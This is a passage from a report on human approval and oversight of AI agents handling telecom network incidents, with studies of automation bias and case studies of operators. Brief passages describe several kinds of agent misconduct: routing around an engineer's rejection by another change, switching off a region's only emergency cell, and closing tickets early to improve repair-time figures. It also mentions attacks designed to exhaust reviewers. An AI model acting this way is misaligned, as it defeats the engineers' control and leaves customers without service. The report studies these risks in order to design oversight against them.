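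A recommendation also has to be specific. *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (Drammeh, 2025) contrasts "investigate recent changes" with an instruction to roll back a named service to a named version. A single prompt produced usable recommendations in 1.7% of trials, while three prompts in sequence, for diagnosis, repair and risk, did so in 100%. The comparison wasn't fair, because software scored the answers partly by looking for version numbers, and in the printed prompts only the three-prompt system received the number of the version to return to. All trials also used one scenario and a very small model. The distinction is still useful because an engineer can check a specific command quickly, but has to repeat the whole diagnosis if the recommendation is vague.

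### What an approval covers

An approval should cover only the commands, target and order that the engineer saw. To enforce this, the control service can compute a fingerprint of the approved text, a short code that changes if any character does, and refuse to run any text whose fingerprint differs. A single approval can still cover the whole sequence, including the final `commit`. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) calls this plan-level approval and lists it as a way to reduce the number of approval prompts.

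The approval also has to expire when the network changes. If North-2 fails at 14:25, North-1 becomes the region's only path, and a policy change on North-1 could cut off the whole region. In this invented example, the operator cancels an approval if a link or router named in the recommendation changes state, if anyone edits the configuration, or after 15 minutes. The agent then has to gather new evidence.

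*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends letting the reviewer modify a proposal as well as approve or reject it. The control service has to check a modified proposal again. For example, an engineer might change the new preference from 100 to 90 to be cautious, but this would move no traffic because North-2 would still have the higher number.

The agent also needs rules for what it may do after an engineer rejects its recommendation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a user denies permission. For example, if the engineer refuses to raise North-1 to 100, the agent could get the same result by lowering North-2 to 80. At the invented operator, a rejection therefore blocks all the agent's changes to that router for this incident until an engineer lifts the block.

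According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, current approval systems share the principle that an agent resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. The record should contain the engineer's name, the time, the exact version of the recommendation and any edits. A shared login would not identify who made the decision, and where the law requires two people, the record needs both names. The record can also show whether engineers are reviewing the recommendations they approve. Hsu and colleagues treat reflexive acceptance in the approval log as proof that an agent doesn't operate at its claimed level of autonomy. If engineers regularly approve core routing changes within eight seconds, those changes aren't getting the review that Tier 3 requires.

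### When nobody answers

Silence should never count as approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that the agent pause if the user doesn't respond, and that the prompt make this clear. But pausing can also do harm, so the operator has to decide in advance what happens after the pause.

| Response | In the routing example | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | No harm until about 17:30 | When customers are already losing service |
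| Escalate | Page a second engineer at 15:10 and the shift leader at 16:10 | In a storm, when everyone has the same long queue |
| Take a safe holding action | At 17:15, pause the operator's own backup transfers, which use 12 Gbit/s on North-2 | When no such action exists, or when people forget to end it |

A holding action has to be safe even if the diagnosis is wrong. Pausing the backups relieves North-2 whatever the cause of the imbalance. Restoring the preference would relieve it much more, but only if North-1 can carry the traffic. Restoring it therefore counts as the repair and still needs approval. Hsu and colleagues similarly require agents at their highest level of autonomy to fall back to a defined and tested safe state.

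The holding action needs its own risk tier and an end time. Only a Tier 1 or 2 action can run without an engineer's answer. The hypothetical operator restarts the backups at midnight, when traffic is low, because otherwise the region could go for weeks without them while the ticket looked harmless. Some incidents have no safe holding action. For example, if link A is unstable at 20:00 and link B has no room for its traffic, the agent should page a second engineer immediately.

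### Do reviewers catch the errors?

All these rules assume that an engineer who reviews a wrong proposal will notice the error. Many companies rely on human reviewers to catch such errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which depend mainly on human evaluation.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more an automated system can do, the less practice and awareness its operators have when they need to intervene. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is neglecting it.

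Excessive reliance is usually called automation bias. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) credits the term to Mosier and colleagues, who divided it into omission and commission errors. An engineer makes an omission error by missing a fault because the agent didn't flag it, and a commission error by abandoning a correct diagnosis for the agent's wrong one. Parasuraman and Manzey later explained such errors as problems of attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). If they are right, telling engineers to be careful won't help much when the engineers have too much to review.

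Recent experiments show that people approve many proposals they should refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through 18 scripted actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages. People who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of the excessive actions. A second group, which decided on ten actions while a model approved the harmless ones, allowed 46.1%. A third group set rules in advance, mostly choosing to be asked, and then allowed 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about.

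Some of these approvals were reasonable, such as letting the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which most people did. Yan also recruited extra participants only for the third group, which weakens that comparison. But participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so an operator can't judge how well engineers review recommendations by asking them whether they feel in control.

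Expert reviewers also miss errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, experts disagreed with only 44% of the errors researchers planted, and with 10% of correct ratings. They often doubted an AI rating without changing their own. A NOC could act on such doubts by adding a "not sure" button that sends the recommendation to a second engineer.

The evidence against automation bias comes mostly from experts doing their usual work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four tested experts on familiar tasks, whereas five of the nine tested paid online workers with no stake in the result. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial with pathologists in which adopting wrong AI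 advice did harm in only 0.2% of observations.

That figure includes all the cases in which the AI was right, so it doesn't show what an operator needs to know, which is the share of wrong proposals that reviewers accept. Still, NOC engineers have more in common with pathologists than with online workers, so the 40% to 67% in Yan's experiment is probably too pessimistic for them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks. None of the experiments here involved network engineers, so the operator has to measure its own reviewers' error rate before it can use the cost rule.

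### Which measures help

A better-designed approval screen can make a large difference. Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four screens, and each volunteer judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
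| User's instructions and full event log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information, which doubled the time people spent on review. The benefit of organising it better is uncertain, because the 95% interval for that last step runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half of all requests were unsafe. If only 2% of the agent's proposals are wrong, engineers will expect fewer errors and may well miss a larger share of them.

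Showing supporting evidence can make people more likely to accept wrong advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a model's help. When physicians judged that a citation supported the model's answer, they adopted correct advice more often (77% instead of 34%) but resisted wrong advice less often (35% instead of 92%). Those who already agreed with the answer may have judged the citations more generously. The result is still a warning for prepared recommendations, which present supporting evidence. Listing the evidence against the diagnosis as well may reduce this effect, though the study didn't test that.

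Clearer summaries have a similar drawback. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed a screen that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster with the screen, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the screen that the agent was right. In an earlier round, people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

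The engineer could also record a diagnosis before seeing the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 randomised trial in which physicians received the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Both approaches improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, so asking for the physician's view first didn't remove the benefit of AI. Neither clearly outperformed AI alone.

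The invented operator requires this first diagnosis only for core routing changes. The engineer sees the alarms, counters and change log, writes one line about the likely cause, and then opens the recommendation. With 25 changes a month, the extra ten minutes each add up to about four hours. An operator could go further and leave these changes entirely to engineers. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by Columbia University's Knight Institute, describes the approver role as best suited to large numbers of low-stakes decisions. For high-stakes work it recommends keeping the person in charge throughout, which would mean Tier 4.

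Planted errors mainly measure the review process. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes them as a test of whether AI monitors and human reviewers together catch flaws in AI companies' research. The invented operator's ten wrong proposals a month show how well the approval queue works, but with eight reviewers, each engineer would see only one or two. That is too few to grade individual engineers, which is probably good, because Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring can turn into workplace surveillance. The control service must also recognise planted proposals and refuse to run them even if someone approves them.

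Rejecting a proposal should take no more effort than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If approval takes one click but rejection requires a written explanation, a tired engineer has a reason to approve. The operator can ask for the explanation later.

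### Review capacity

Careful review takes time that an operator may not have. Suppose the invented operator has sorted more of its incidents, so that the agent resolves 8,000 of the 20,000 a month alone and hands 12,000 to engineers. Each review takes six minutes:

**12,000 × 6 minutes = 72,000 minutes = 1,200 hours**

If engineers review 12,000 recommendations a month and spend six minutes on each, the reviews take 1,200 hours. That is full-time work for eight engineers at 150 hours a month each. An operator with only four engineers has 600 hours, or three minutes per review.

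Eight is a minimum, because it leaves no spare time and incidents don't arrive evenly. The average is about 17 an hour, but a storm might produce 200 in an hour, which would take 20 hours to review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* warns that a surge of flagged actions can greatly increase the time before anyone reviews and fixes them. An attacker could cause a surge deliberately. According to the Singapore Consensus, Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

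No experiment here shows how halving an engineer's time would affect accuracy, but *Counting the Bandages* (2026) offers a rough analogy. An AI model reviewing company reports caught a third of the planted errors with one lookup and all of them with nine. Each additional lookup helped less than the one before, so halving the lookups should lose fewer than half of the errors caught.

The next calculation assumes that the agent is wrong in 2% of cases and that engineers catch 75% of its errors when they have six minutes, as in the earlier cost example, but only 50% when they have three.

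| | Six minutes per review | Three minutes per review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals among 12,000 | 240 | 240 |
| Wrong proposals that engineers miss | 60 | 120 |
| Expected monthly loss from 25 core routing changes | €250,000 | €500,000 |

Suppose that 6,000 of the 12,000 incidents are low-risk repairs, such as cell restarts, where a mistake costs €400. Reviewing each of these for three minutes prevents 60 errors a month, which saves €24,000. If the operator moved them to Tier 1 instead, the four engineers would have six minutes for each remaining incident, and the expected loss from core routing changes would fall by €250,000 a month, about ten times what reviewing the low-risk repairs saves.

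The operator could also give core routing changes their own queue. At half an hour each, 25 changes a month take 12.5 hours, about 2% of the four engineers' time. A separate queue is worth having however the tiers are set, but it may not fully solve the problem, because an engineer who has spent a shift approving 150 routine proposals may treat a core change the same way, even with half an hour to review it. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. It would be better for someone who isn't approving routine proposals that day to handle the core queue.

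Fewer requests don't guarantee more careful review, either. In Yan's experiment, people who saw 10 requests were no stricter than those who saw 18. But the 18 decisions took little more than two minutes, so the experiment can't show what happens over an eight-hour shift.

Some approval prompts are unnecessary at any tier. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's report that its coding agent produced 84% fewer prompts when it could act freely inside an isolated environment. A NOC agent could run tests on the digital twin without asking for approval.

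The choice of agent also affects how much work engineers have to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. At 20,000 incidents a month and six minutes per review, that difference is 192 hours a month, more than one full-time engineer works. An operator comparing agents should therefore ask how much review each one needs to reach a given error rate.

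### Keeping engineers' skills

Even with enough time, engineers can review a recommendation well only if they still know the work. At the invented operator, first-line staff used to learn how cells behave by restarting thousands of them, but the agent now does the restarts. Engineers still handle emergency-call routing faults, which occur twice a month. If 20 engineers share them, each handles about one every ten months. The engineers lose the routine practice and keep the rare, difficult cases, much as Bainbridge described.

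Mitchell and colleagues argue that using AI agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. Their paper is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of work and from users' own accounts. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that evaluating a search result is much easier than following an agent through a plan with many steps.

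D'Antonio and Xie (2025) report in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* that new members of a support team at Amazon Web Services learned procedures faster by following an AI agent's suggestions during incidents. They didn't measure this, and following correct suggestions doesn't necessarily teach someone to recognise a wrong one.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. The invented operator reserves 80 of its 4,000 stalled cells a month, or 2%, for engineers to diagnose without the agent's help. Even at €100 per cell for the extra work and delay, this costs €8,000 a month. The operator also learns how often engineers get the diagnosis right by themselves. Rare faults need simulation exercises, because ten months is too long to wait for practice.

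### Learning from corrections

When an engineer changes or rejects a recommendation, the operator learns something that may be missing from its procedures. D'Antonio and Xie built a system to capture this. One agent used the team's runbook, its written procedures, to comment on each new ticket. After engineers resolved the incident, a second agent compared the first agent's assessment with what the engineers had done and proposed changes to the runbook. An engineer had to review each proposed change.

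D'Antonio and Xie tested the system for 17 weeks with eight engineers and 232 incidents. The agent suggested runbook edits only in the second phase. According to their weekly tables, engineers submitted 28 runbook changes for 77 tickets in the first phase and 21 for 155 tickets in the second, so updates per ticket fell after the agent began suggesting them. The paper's text gives 28 changes for the whole study, which matches only the first-phase total in the tables. Repair times fell in the first phase but rose again to more than eight days in some weeks of the second. D'Antonio and Xie acknowledge that their figures don't prove a benefit, though the engineers liked the system and wanted to keep it.

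Three of their findings are useful for a NOC. People had to review the agent's edits, because it once proposed checking a log file that didn't exist. The agent also shouldn't be able to read its own earlier feedback, or it may treat a wrong suggestion as support for another. Engineers made fewer updates per ticket in the busiest weeks, so an operator that wants better procedures has to set aside time for updates.

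In the routing example, suppose the engineer makes the phone call and learns that the new card can't carry full traffic until a software update that evening. The engineer rejects the change and approves pausing the backups instead. The agent then drafts a new step for the procedure, which requires confirming that the replacement equipment is ready for full load before restoring a value after maintenance. A second engineer reviews the step, and the operator tests it on old incidents before the agent uses it.

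The operator shouldn't treat approvals as proof that the agent was right. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, developers train the system on those approvals, and the system then produces more such summaries. The invented operator therefore updates its procedures based on what happened in the network after each repair, and counts an approved change that later failed as an error in both the agent's recommendation and the review.

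## What operators let agents do in 2026

Telecom operators publish more about what their agents can do than about what the agents may do without an engineer's approval, and even less about who closes the ticket. The table below compares seven deployments, one of which is a supplier's product.

| Deployment | Runs without approval | Needs approval | Who closes the ticket | Reported result | Who reports it | Outside check |
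|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Telekom, radio network | Capacity and configuration changes around large public events | Critical changes | Not stated | Over 100 actions in the first month | Operator | None reported |
| nbn with Ericsson, fixed wireless | Corrections for one kind of weather interference, and their rollback | Not stated | Not stated | Level 4.0 for this scenario | Supplier | TM Forum |
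| Globe, radio faults | Adjusting nearby cells to cover for a failed one | Choice of repair for fibre faults | Software, after a technician's visit | Score of 3.23 | Operator and TM Forum | TM Forum |
| T-Mobile US, radio network | Antenna adjustments, apparently | Not stated | Not stated | About 30,000 adjustments in one storm | Operator | None reported |
| China Mobile, NOCs | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 30% shorter repair time, over 30% less back-office staffing | Operator, cited by TM Forum | Of some autonomy scores, not of these savings |
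| O2 Telefónica Germany | Nothing, for its new assistant | Every repair the assistant suggests | Not stated | None yet | Operator | None reported |
| Nokia with Google Cloud (product) | Diagnosis | Every step | Not stated | Faults resolved 50% to 80% faster | Suppliers | None reported |

Only Globe, an operator in the Philippines, explains how its tickets get closed. Of the systems in the table, those at Deutsche Telekom, O2 Telefónica and Nokia use generative AI, and Ericsson describes nbn's as an AI agent. The adjustments at T-Mobile US and Globe could come from older automation, so they are weaker evidence about agents, but they still show what operators let software change by itself.

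### Deutsche Telekom: from radio to the whole network

Deutsche Telekom has used its RAN Guardian in Germany since November 2025. According to the company's *AI agents for mobile network* (2025), the system prepares the radio access network (RAN), the part made up of masts and cells, for crowds. One agent searches public websites and social media for upcoming events and estimates their size. Another checks whether the nearby antennas have enough capacity, monitors them and recommends changes if the load gets too high. A third makes the changes, for example by reallocating capacity, and records the results.

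Deutsche Telekom reports that the system triggered over 100 actions at Christmas markets in its first month. During Carnival in February 2026, it identified about 130 events with more than 10,000 expected visitors each. It checked all 611 mobile sites serving them and adjusted the five that reached peak load. Deutsche Telekom also reports that the system identified 237,000 events for 2026, but this figure counts detected events, not changes to the network.

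The agent therefore seems to spend most of its time monitoring, and it deals mainly with congestion, not broken equipment. Its record is also short. By the rule of three, even 100 correct actions in a row would not rule out an error rate of 3%, and Deutsche Telekom doesn't say how many of the actions were correct.

Ahmed Hafez, who leads Deutsche Telekom's network strategy, described its safeguards at a conference covered in TelecomTV's *Deutsche Telekom outlines rapid progress towards being AI native* (2025). Agents choose from a finite list of actions, all of which he considers safe. They make most decisions themselves, while a human team reviews what they do and can stop them at any time. This corresponds to Tier 1 or Tier 2, depending on whether the team reviews each action before closure. A finite list is a good safeguard, but it also needs conditions for using the actions, because some,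 such as moving traffic from link A to link B, are safe only at certain times of day.

In early 2026 Deutsche Telekom announced a second system, MINDR, which covers the whole network, including the core and the transport links that connect it to the masts. It planned the first production releases for later that year. In the announcement, the company promises "controlled remediation" but doesn't specify which repairs need an engineer. Tomás (2026), in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation*, reports that the operator is keeping human approval for critical changes. That rule is sensible, but its effect depends on which changes count as critical. If only core routing changes did, for instance, an agent could still overload a link that serves 18 masts without anyone having approved the change.

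Operators have good reason to be more careful outside the radio network. In TelecomTV's *Data translation a massive hurdle for AI-native telcos, says DT's Hafez*, Hafez estimates that the network has at least 100 functions, which produce 500 to 1,000 types of data. A single service can depend on 20 or 30 of these functions. Some of the data has misleading names or no description, and he says it is not ready for machines to use. An agent that calculates a blast radius from such data could easily miss a dependency.

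MINDR has several agents assess each suspected root cause together, which Deutsche Telekom (2026) expects to reduce false positives. Joint assessment should catch some careless errors, but it will be less effective against errors in the data, because the agents may all read the same wrong entry and they all use Google's Gemini models.

Deutsche Telekom also controls agents from outside the model. In TM Forum's *Why governance is key to Deutsche Telekom's new AI-centric architecture*, its chief architect, Shekhar Kulkarni, says that every agent must be registered and that suppliers' agents can reach the operator's systems only through its own gateway. Suppliers must hand over logs that show what their agents did. The operator tracks how often agents succeed and how often they escalate to a person. Published success and escalation rates would be better evidence of the agents' reliability than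 the number of events they detect.

### nbn and the standard flow

The Australian operator nbn lets an agent deal with atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals and can cause interference on nbn's fixed wireless network, which covers 800,000 homes and businesses. Ericsson (2026), which supplies the software, reports that the agent turns service goals into tasks, predicts when service will degrade and finds the cause. It then compares possible corrections and carries one out, and it can roll the correction back.

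Ducting is probably a good problem to let an agent fix without review. It recurs, so the agent can build a track record. No equipment is broken, so a technician couldn't help, and the interference ends when the weather changes. A wrong correction might slow some customers' connections, but software can usually restore the old radio settings.

TM Forum gave the system the highest mark in all eight capability areas, for a score of 4.0. But Ericsson doesn't report how many ducting events the agent handled, how often it rolled back a correction, or how much service improved. In an article on Malaysia's first 5G network, Wong (2025) reports an earlier validation based on the same Ericsson product, so the two results are not fully independent.

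Ericsson says the agent works "without human intervention in the standard operational flow". The words "standard operational flow" can exclude a lot. The invented operator's agent restarts about 4,000 stalled cells a month on its own, so the operator could make the same claim about those restarts. But it has sorted only its first five classes, so engineers are still involved in the other 16,000 incidents. Even for restarts, the standard flow excludes cases where a technician is working on the cell, readings contradict each other, or the restart fails.

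Telecoms Tech News suggests asking what counts as a non-standard case, how often such cases occur, and who is on duty when they do. Ericsson doesn't answer these questions in its announcement. For nbn, non-standard cases might include ducting that coincides with a faulty radio, or a failed rollback. An engineer would also have the least time in these cases to understand what the agent had done.

### What an outside check found at Globe

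TM Forum's *DTW Ignite new AN level assessment service validates progress toward Level 4* (2025) presents the validation service as an independent audit of the scores operators give themselves. Its *ANLAV Report* (2025) describes the review of Globe in unusual detail. Globe claimed 3.41 for its handling of radio faults, and TM Forum lowered this to 3.23 in its first review.

Globe also published its mix of faults, which is missing from most of the other announcements. It counted 63,054 faults between January and October 2025. The table shows the four types Globe chose as evidence. The last column is partly inferred.

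| Fault | Share of all faults | What the software does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| External power failure | 68% | Predicts when a site's batteries will run out | Restore the power |
| Faulty transceiver | 13% | Adjusts nearby cells to cover the gap | Repair or replace the equipment |
| Fault on the link between a mast's radio and its processing unit | 6% | Measures where the fibre is cut, proposes a repair and sends a technician | Confirm the choice and mend the fibre |
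| Expired security key | 0% | Sends a warning | Renew the key |

When a cell fails, software chooses new radio settings for neighbouring cells, applies them without approval and checks whether service has improved. For a cut fibre, a person has to confirm the proposed repair. Software handles both cases well, but the new radio settings only work around the failed cell, and a technician still has to repair the fibre on site.

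Globe is also the clearest case of automated closure. Once the field work is complete, the system that manages technicians starts closing the ticket and fills in the root cause. None of the four steps Globe lists in this flow checks that traffic has returned, although a check may take place elsewhere. Without one, the ticket could be closed when a technician has repaired only one of two breaks.

The audit was a real check, because the reviewer lowered several marks, but the reviewer assessed documents Globe supplied and did not count successful repairs. Power failures carry 70% of the weight in the score. TM Forum gave this category the top mark for automatic execution but noted that a concrete example would help.

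The security result is even weaker. Globe said it would present the most common fault in each group, but for security it presented expired keys, even though it had no cases of these in ten months and had recorded 994 unauthorised access attempts. TM Forum gave expired keys the top mark for generating a solution, although the software only warned the user. A validated score is better evidence than a press release, but it doesn't measure how often software repairs the network correctly.

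### T-Mobile US and China Mobile

T-Mobile US made about 30,000 antenna adjustments during Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, when more than a million customers lost electricity. Its technology chief, John Saw, gave the figure at an industry conference, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*. Such adjustments can let a working mast cover part of a failed mast's area. Engineers almost certainly didn't approve each one, since the approvals would have taken 500 hours at a minute each.

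A low cap on an agent's actions, such as the invented operator's 20 restarts an hour, would be a serious drawback in a storm like this. A higher cap for storms seems reasonable if each adjustment is small and reversible, but operators should still limit how many neighbouring antennas change together. Saw's figure counts actions, so it doesn't show how many customers stayed connected because of them or how many adjustments made coverage worse.

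China Mobile makes larger claims, reporting that it cut average repair times by 30% and back-office operations and maintenance staff by more than 30% after reaching Level 4 in its NOCs, according to Fierce Network's account of TM Forum's March report. Two of its regional companies, in Henan and Guangdong, have validated scores of 4.0 for faults in the IP network, which carries data between sites, according to Bain. These scores suggest that high autonomy is possible outside the radio network, but they don't show which repairs the software may carry out and close without an engineer.

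### Assistants that leave the repair to engineers

O2 Telefónica in Germany has taken a more cautious approach with its Network Operations Agent, which is an assistant in the sense used here. RCR Wireless News reports that it analyses network data and suggests diagnostic steps and solutions that worked before. Engineers can ask it questions at their own level of expertise, and new employees can use it for training.

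The operator wants software to process a larger share of its tickets automatically, but it gives no current share or target. It expects that by 2030 systems will resolve many problems on their own in normal operation, and engineers will handle the complex or unusual ones. Its parent company, Telefónica, already had 12 Level 4 (highly autonomous) use cases at the end of 2025, so an operator group can have highly autonomous use cases while engineers in one of its NOCs are only starting to use an assistant.

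Nokia's product goes further, using agents built on Gemini to diagnose faults and propose fixes, with a person approving every step, TeckNexus reports. This puts every action in Tier 3 of the four-tier scale. The suppliers see this approval as one reason the automation should last when earlier attempts stalled.

Early results suggest that the product cuts the time to resolve a fault by more than half, and sometimes by 80%. TeckNexus doesn't name an operator behind these figures, so they need confirmation. They are plausible, though, because most of the time saved in Wu and colleagues' 5G core test also came from faster analysis, which doesn't require removing the engineer's approval.

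### Which actions operators release first

Operators seem to start with adjustments that work around a problem. T-Mobile US changed its antennas while masts had no power, Globe's software uses neighbouring cells to cover a gap, and Deutsche Telekom shifts capacity towards a crowd. In each case the software changes radio settings in a limited area and can usually change them back. If the adjustment fails, engineers still have the original problem, but they often aren't much worse off.

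Energy saving was another early use. The Danish operator TDC NET has used Ericsson's software for this since May 2024, and Converge Digest's *Ericsson and TDC NET achieve Level 4 autonomy certification from TM Forum* calls its Level 4 certification the first in the world. The software cut energy use per gigabyte by roughly 5% in the part of the network where it ran. However, energy saving isn't always low-risk. In Sharma's example, an agent switched off a region's only emergency cell to save energy.

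Restarts may be the next action that operators let agents take. Chunghwa Telecom, a Taiwanese operator, describes a radio fault assistant that identifies sites at risk, estimates the impact and chooses the best restart action in a closed loop. Of these cases, this is the closest to the invented operator's stalled cell. The description comes from evidence that Chunghwa itself provided for an assessment.

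Industry-wide scores fit this order. In Bain's data, energy saving, service assurance and network optimisation average 3.9, compared with 2.7 for fault management, though few operators have tested network optimisation. Risk may not be the only reason. Bain notes that operators favour uses that are easy to measure and that suppliers often support. Energy consumption can be read from a meter, but checking whether a fault was diagnosed correctly takes much more work.

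Engineers more often still choose the repair, even where software carries it out. Ooredoo Kuwait (2026) grades its radio fault system A for execution but B for decision-making. Under TM Forum's grading, that B means the system evaluates several solutions and a person confirms one, as in Tier 3. Globe applies the same rule to decisions about fibre faults, and Deutsche Telekom requires human approval for critical changes. People also do the physical repairs.

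### Who handles the exceptions

TeckNexus found that none of the 50 operators in its sample had removed the human reviewer from exception handling. That seems to include even the most advanced operators, because Telecoms Tech News reports that 60% of the Asia-Pacific operators in the sample have reached what TeckNexus calls advanced autonomy. China Mobile, China Unicom, SoftBank and SK Telecom lead that group.

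The finding is useful but imprecise. Telecoms Tech News says only that TeckNexus tracked the operators, not how it chose them or checked their practices. Even if the 50 were a random sample and none had removed the reviewer, up to 6% of all operators could still have done so, by the rule of three. The definition of an exception matters even more. If it means any case that software can't handle, a person will be involved almost by definition, and an operator could keep its reviewer while reducing exceptions to nearly zero.

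In an editorial in Agile Telco (2026), George Malim writes that few operators are ready to rely only on agents and that people still have to handle non-routine work. He expects some smaller NOCs to run without staff while their engineers move to larger centres. This would make the handover harder, because an engineer in a distant centre may know little about the local network.

The Next Generation Mobile Networks Alliance (NGMN), an association led by mobile operators, said in August 2026 that the industry needs to agree on trustworthiness, explainability, governance and human oversight before agentic AI can scale, according to Telecoms Tech News. Luke Ibbetson of Vodafone described these capabilities as the route to trusted Level 4 autonomy.

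NGMN supports keeping people involved, but "human oversight" could mean approving each repair, checking a sample or being able to stop the agent, which require very different amounts of work. A common definition would help operators compare suppliers, since Nokia's approval at every step and Deutsche Telekom's review of actions that agents choose themselves could both count as oversight.

### Claimed gains in repair time and staffing

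The claimed reductions in repair time range from 6% to 80%. CCS Insight's *Improving Service Quality with AI-Powered End-to-End Automation* gives the figures for the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Jiangsu, and Fierce Network gives the figure for the Indonesian operator Telkomsel.

| Who | What became faster | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|
| Nokia with Google Cloud | Fault resolution | 50% to 80% |
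| China Mobile | Resolution of faults and customer complaints | 30% |
| An operator in Jiangsu | Recovery from targeted faults | 15% |
| An operator in Shandong | Resolution of incidents across several networks | 10% |
| Telkomsel, trial in eastern Indonesia | Repair | 6% |

The suppliers' figure is the highest, which is a reason for caution, but all five figures could be accurate because they measure different things. An agent can make one class of repair much faster and barely change the overall average. Suppose the invented operator takes 30 minutes to restart each of its 4,000 stalled cells and two hours to resolve each of the other 16,000 incidents, an average of 102 minutes. If an agent cuts each restart to five minutes, a supplier could advertise an 83% reduction, while the average in the operator's annual report would fall by only 5%, to 97 minutes.

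A buyer therefore needs to know what mix of incidents a percentage covers. China Mobile's figure combines faults with customer complaints, and an operator could shorten the combined average by answering complaints faster without repairing any faults sooner. The mix can also change between measurements. In a year with few typhoons, for example, Globe could have fewer power failures and a different average repair time even if its software stayed the same.

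The baseline is often just as unclear. In November 2025 Deutsche Telekom said work that had taken roughly an hour now took a few minutes. A few months later it said that the time needed to manage major events had fallen from hours to around a minute, an improvement of more than 95%. Both statements can be true only if they describe different tasks or the baseline changed. They also measure how long it takes to manage an event, not how long customers are without service.

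None of the claims in the table includes a count of wrong repairs or false closures. This is the most serious omission, because an agent can shorten its average repair time by closing tickets too early. If 5% of tickets come back as new incidents, each with its own short repair time, the average may fall while customers wait longer. To interpret the reduction in repair time, an operator would need the reopening rates for the same classes of incident before and after the agent was introduced.

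China Mobile's staffing figure, a 30% reduction in back-office work, could mean that people lost their jobs, moved to other work or handled more incidents with the same team. It also doesn't show whether engineers still have enough time to review what the agents hand over.

Vodafone Germany announced in November 2026 that it would cut about 2,300 roles over two financial years. It expects AI to analyse network disruptions and develop solutions, among other tasks, according to TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (7-13 Nov 2026)* (2026). The cuts also reflect changes in sales and customer service and a simpler company structure, so they don't indicate how much NOC work agents can do. An operator that removes engineers before measuring its agents' error rate may have too few reviewers left to measure it.

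### Failures that announcements leave out

Neither Deutsche Telekom nor Ericsson mentions a wrong action by an agent in its announcements. TeckNexus discusses a wrong action by a chain of agents only as a hypothetical and describes no actual outage. The lack of reported errors is only weak evidence that agents are safe, because companies write announcements to report successes.

Outages caused by agents may also be hard to recognise from outside. The Rogers, AT&T and Optus outages are well documented because millions of customers noticed or people died, and investigators then reconstructed each step. If an agent left one rural cell without service for a night, the outage would probably appear in the statistics as an equipment fault. If an engineer had approved the repair, the operator might record the cause as human error. Regulators could identify such cases by asking on their outage forms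 whether software chose the last change before the failure and whether anyone reviewed it.
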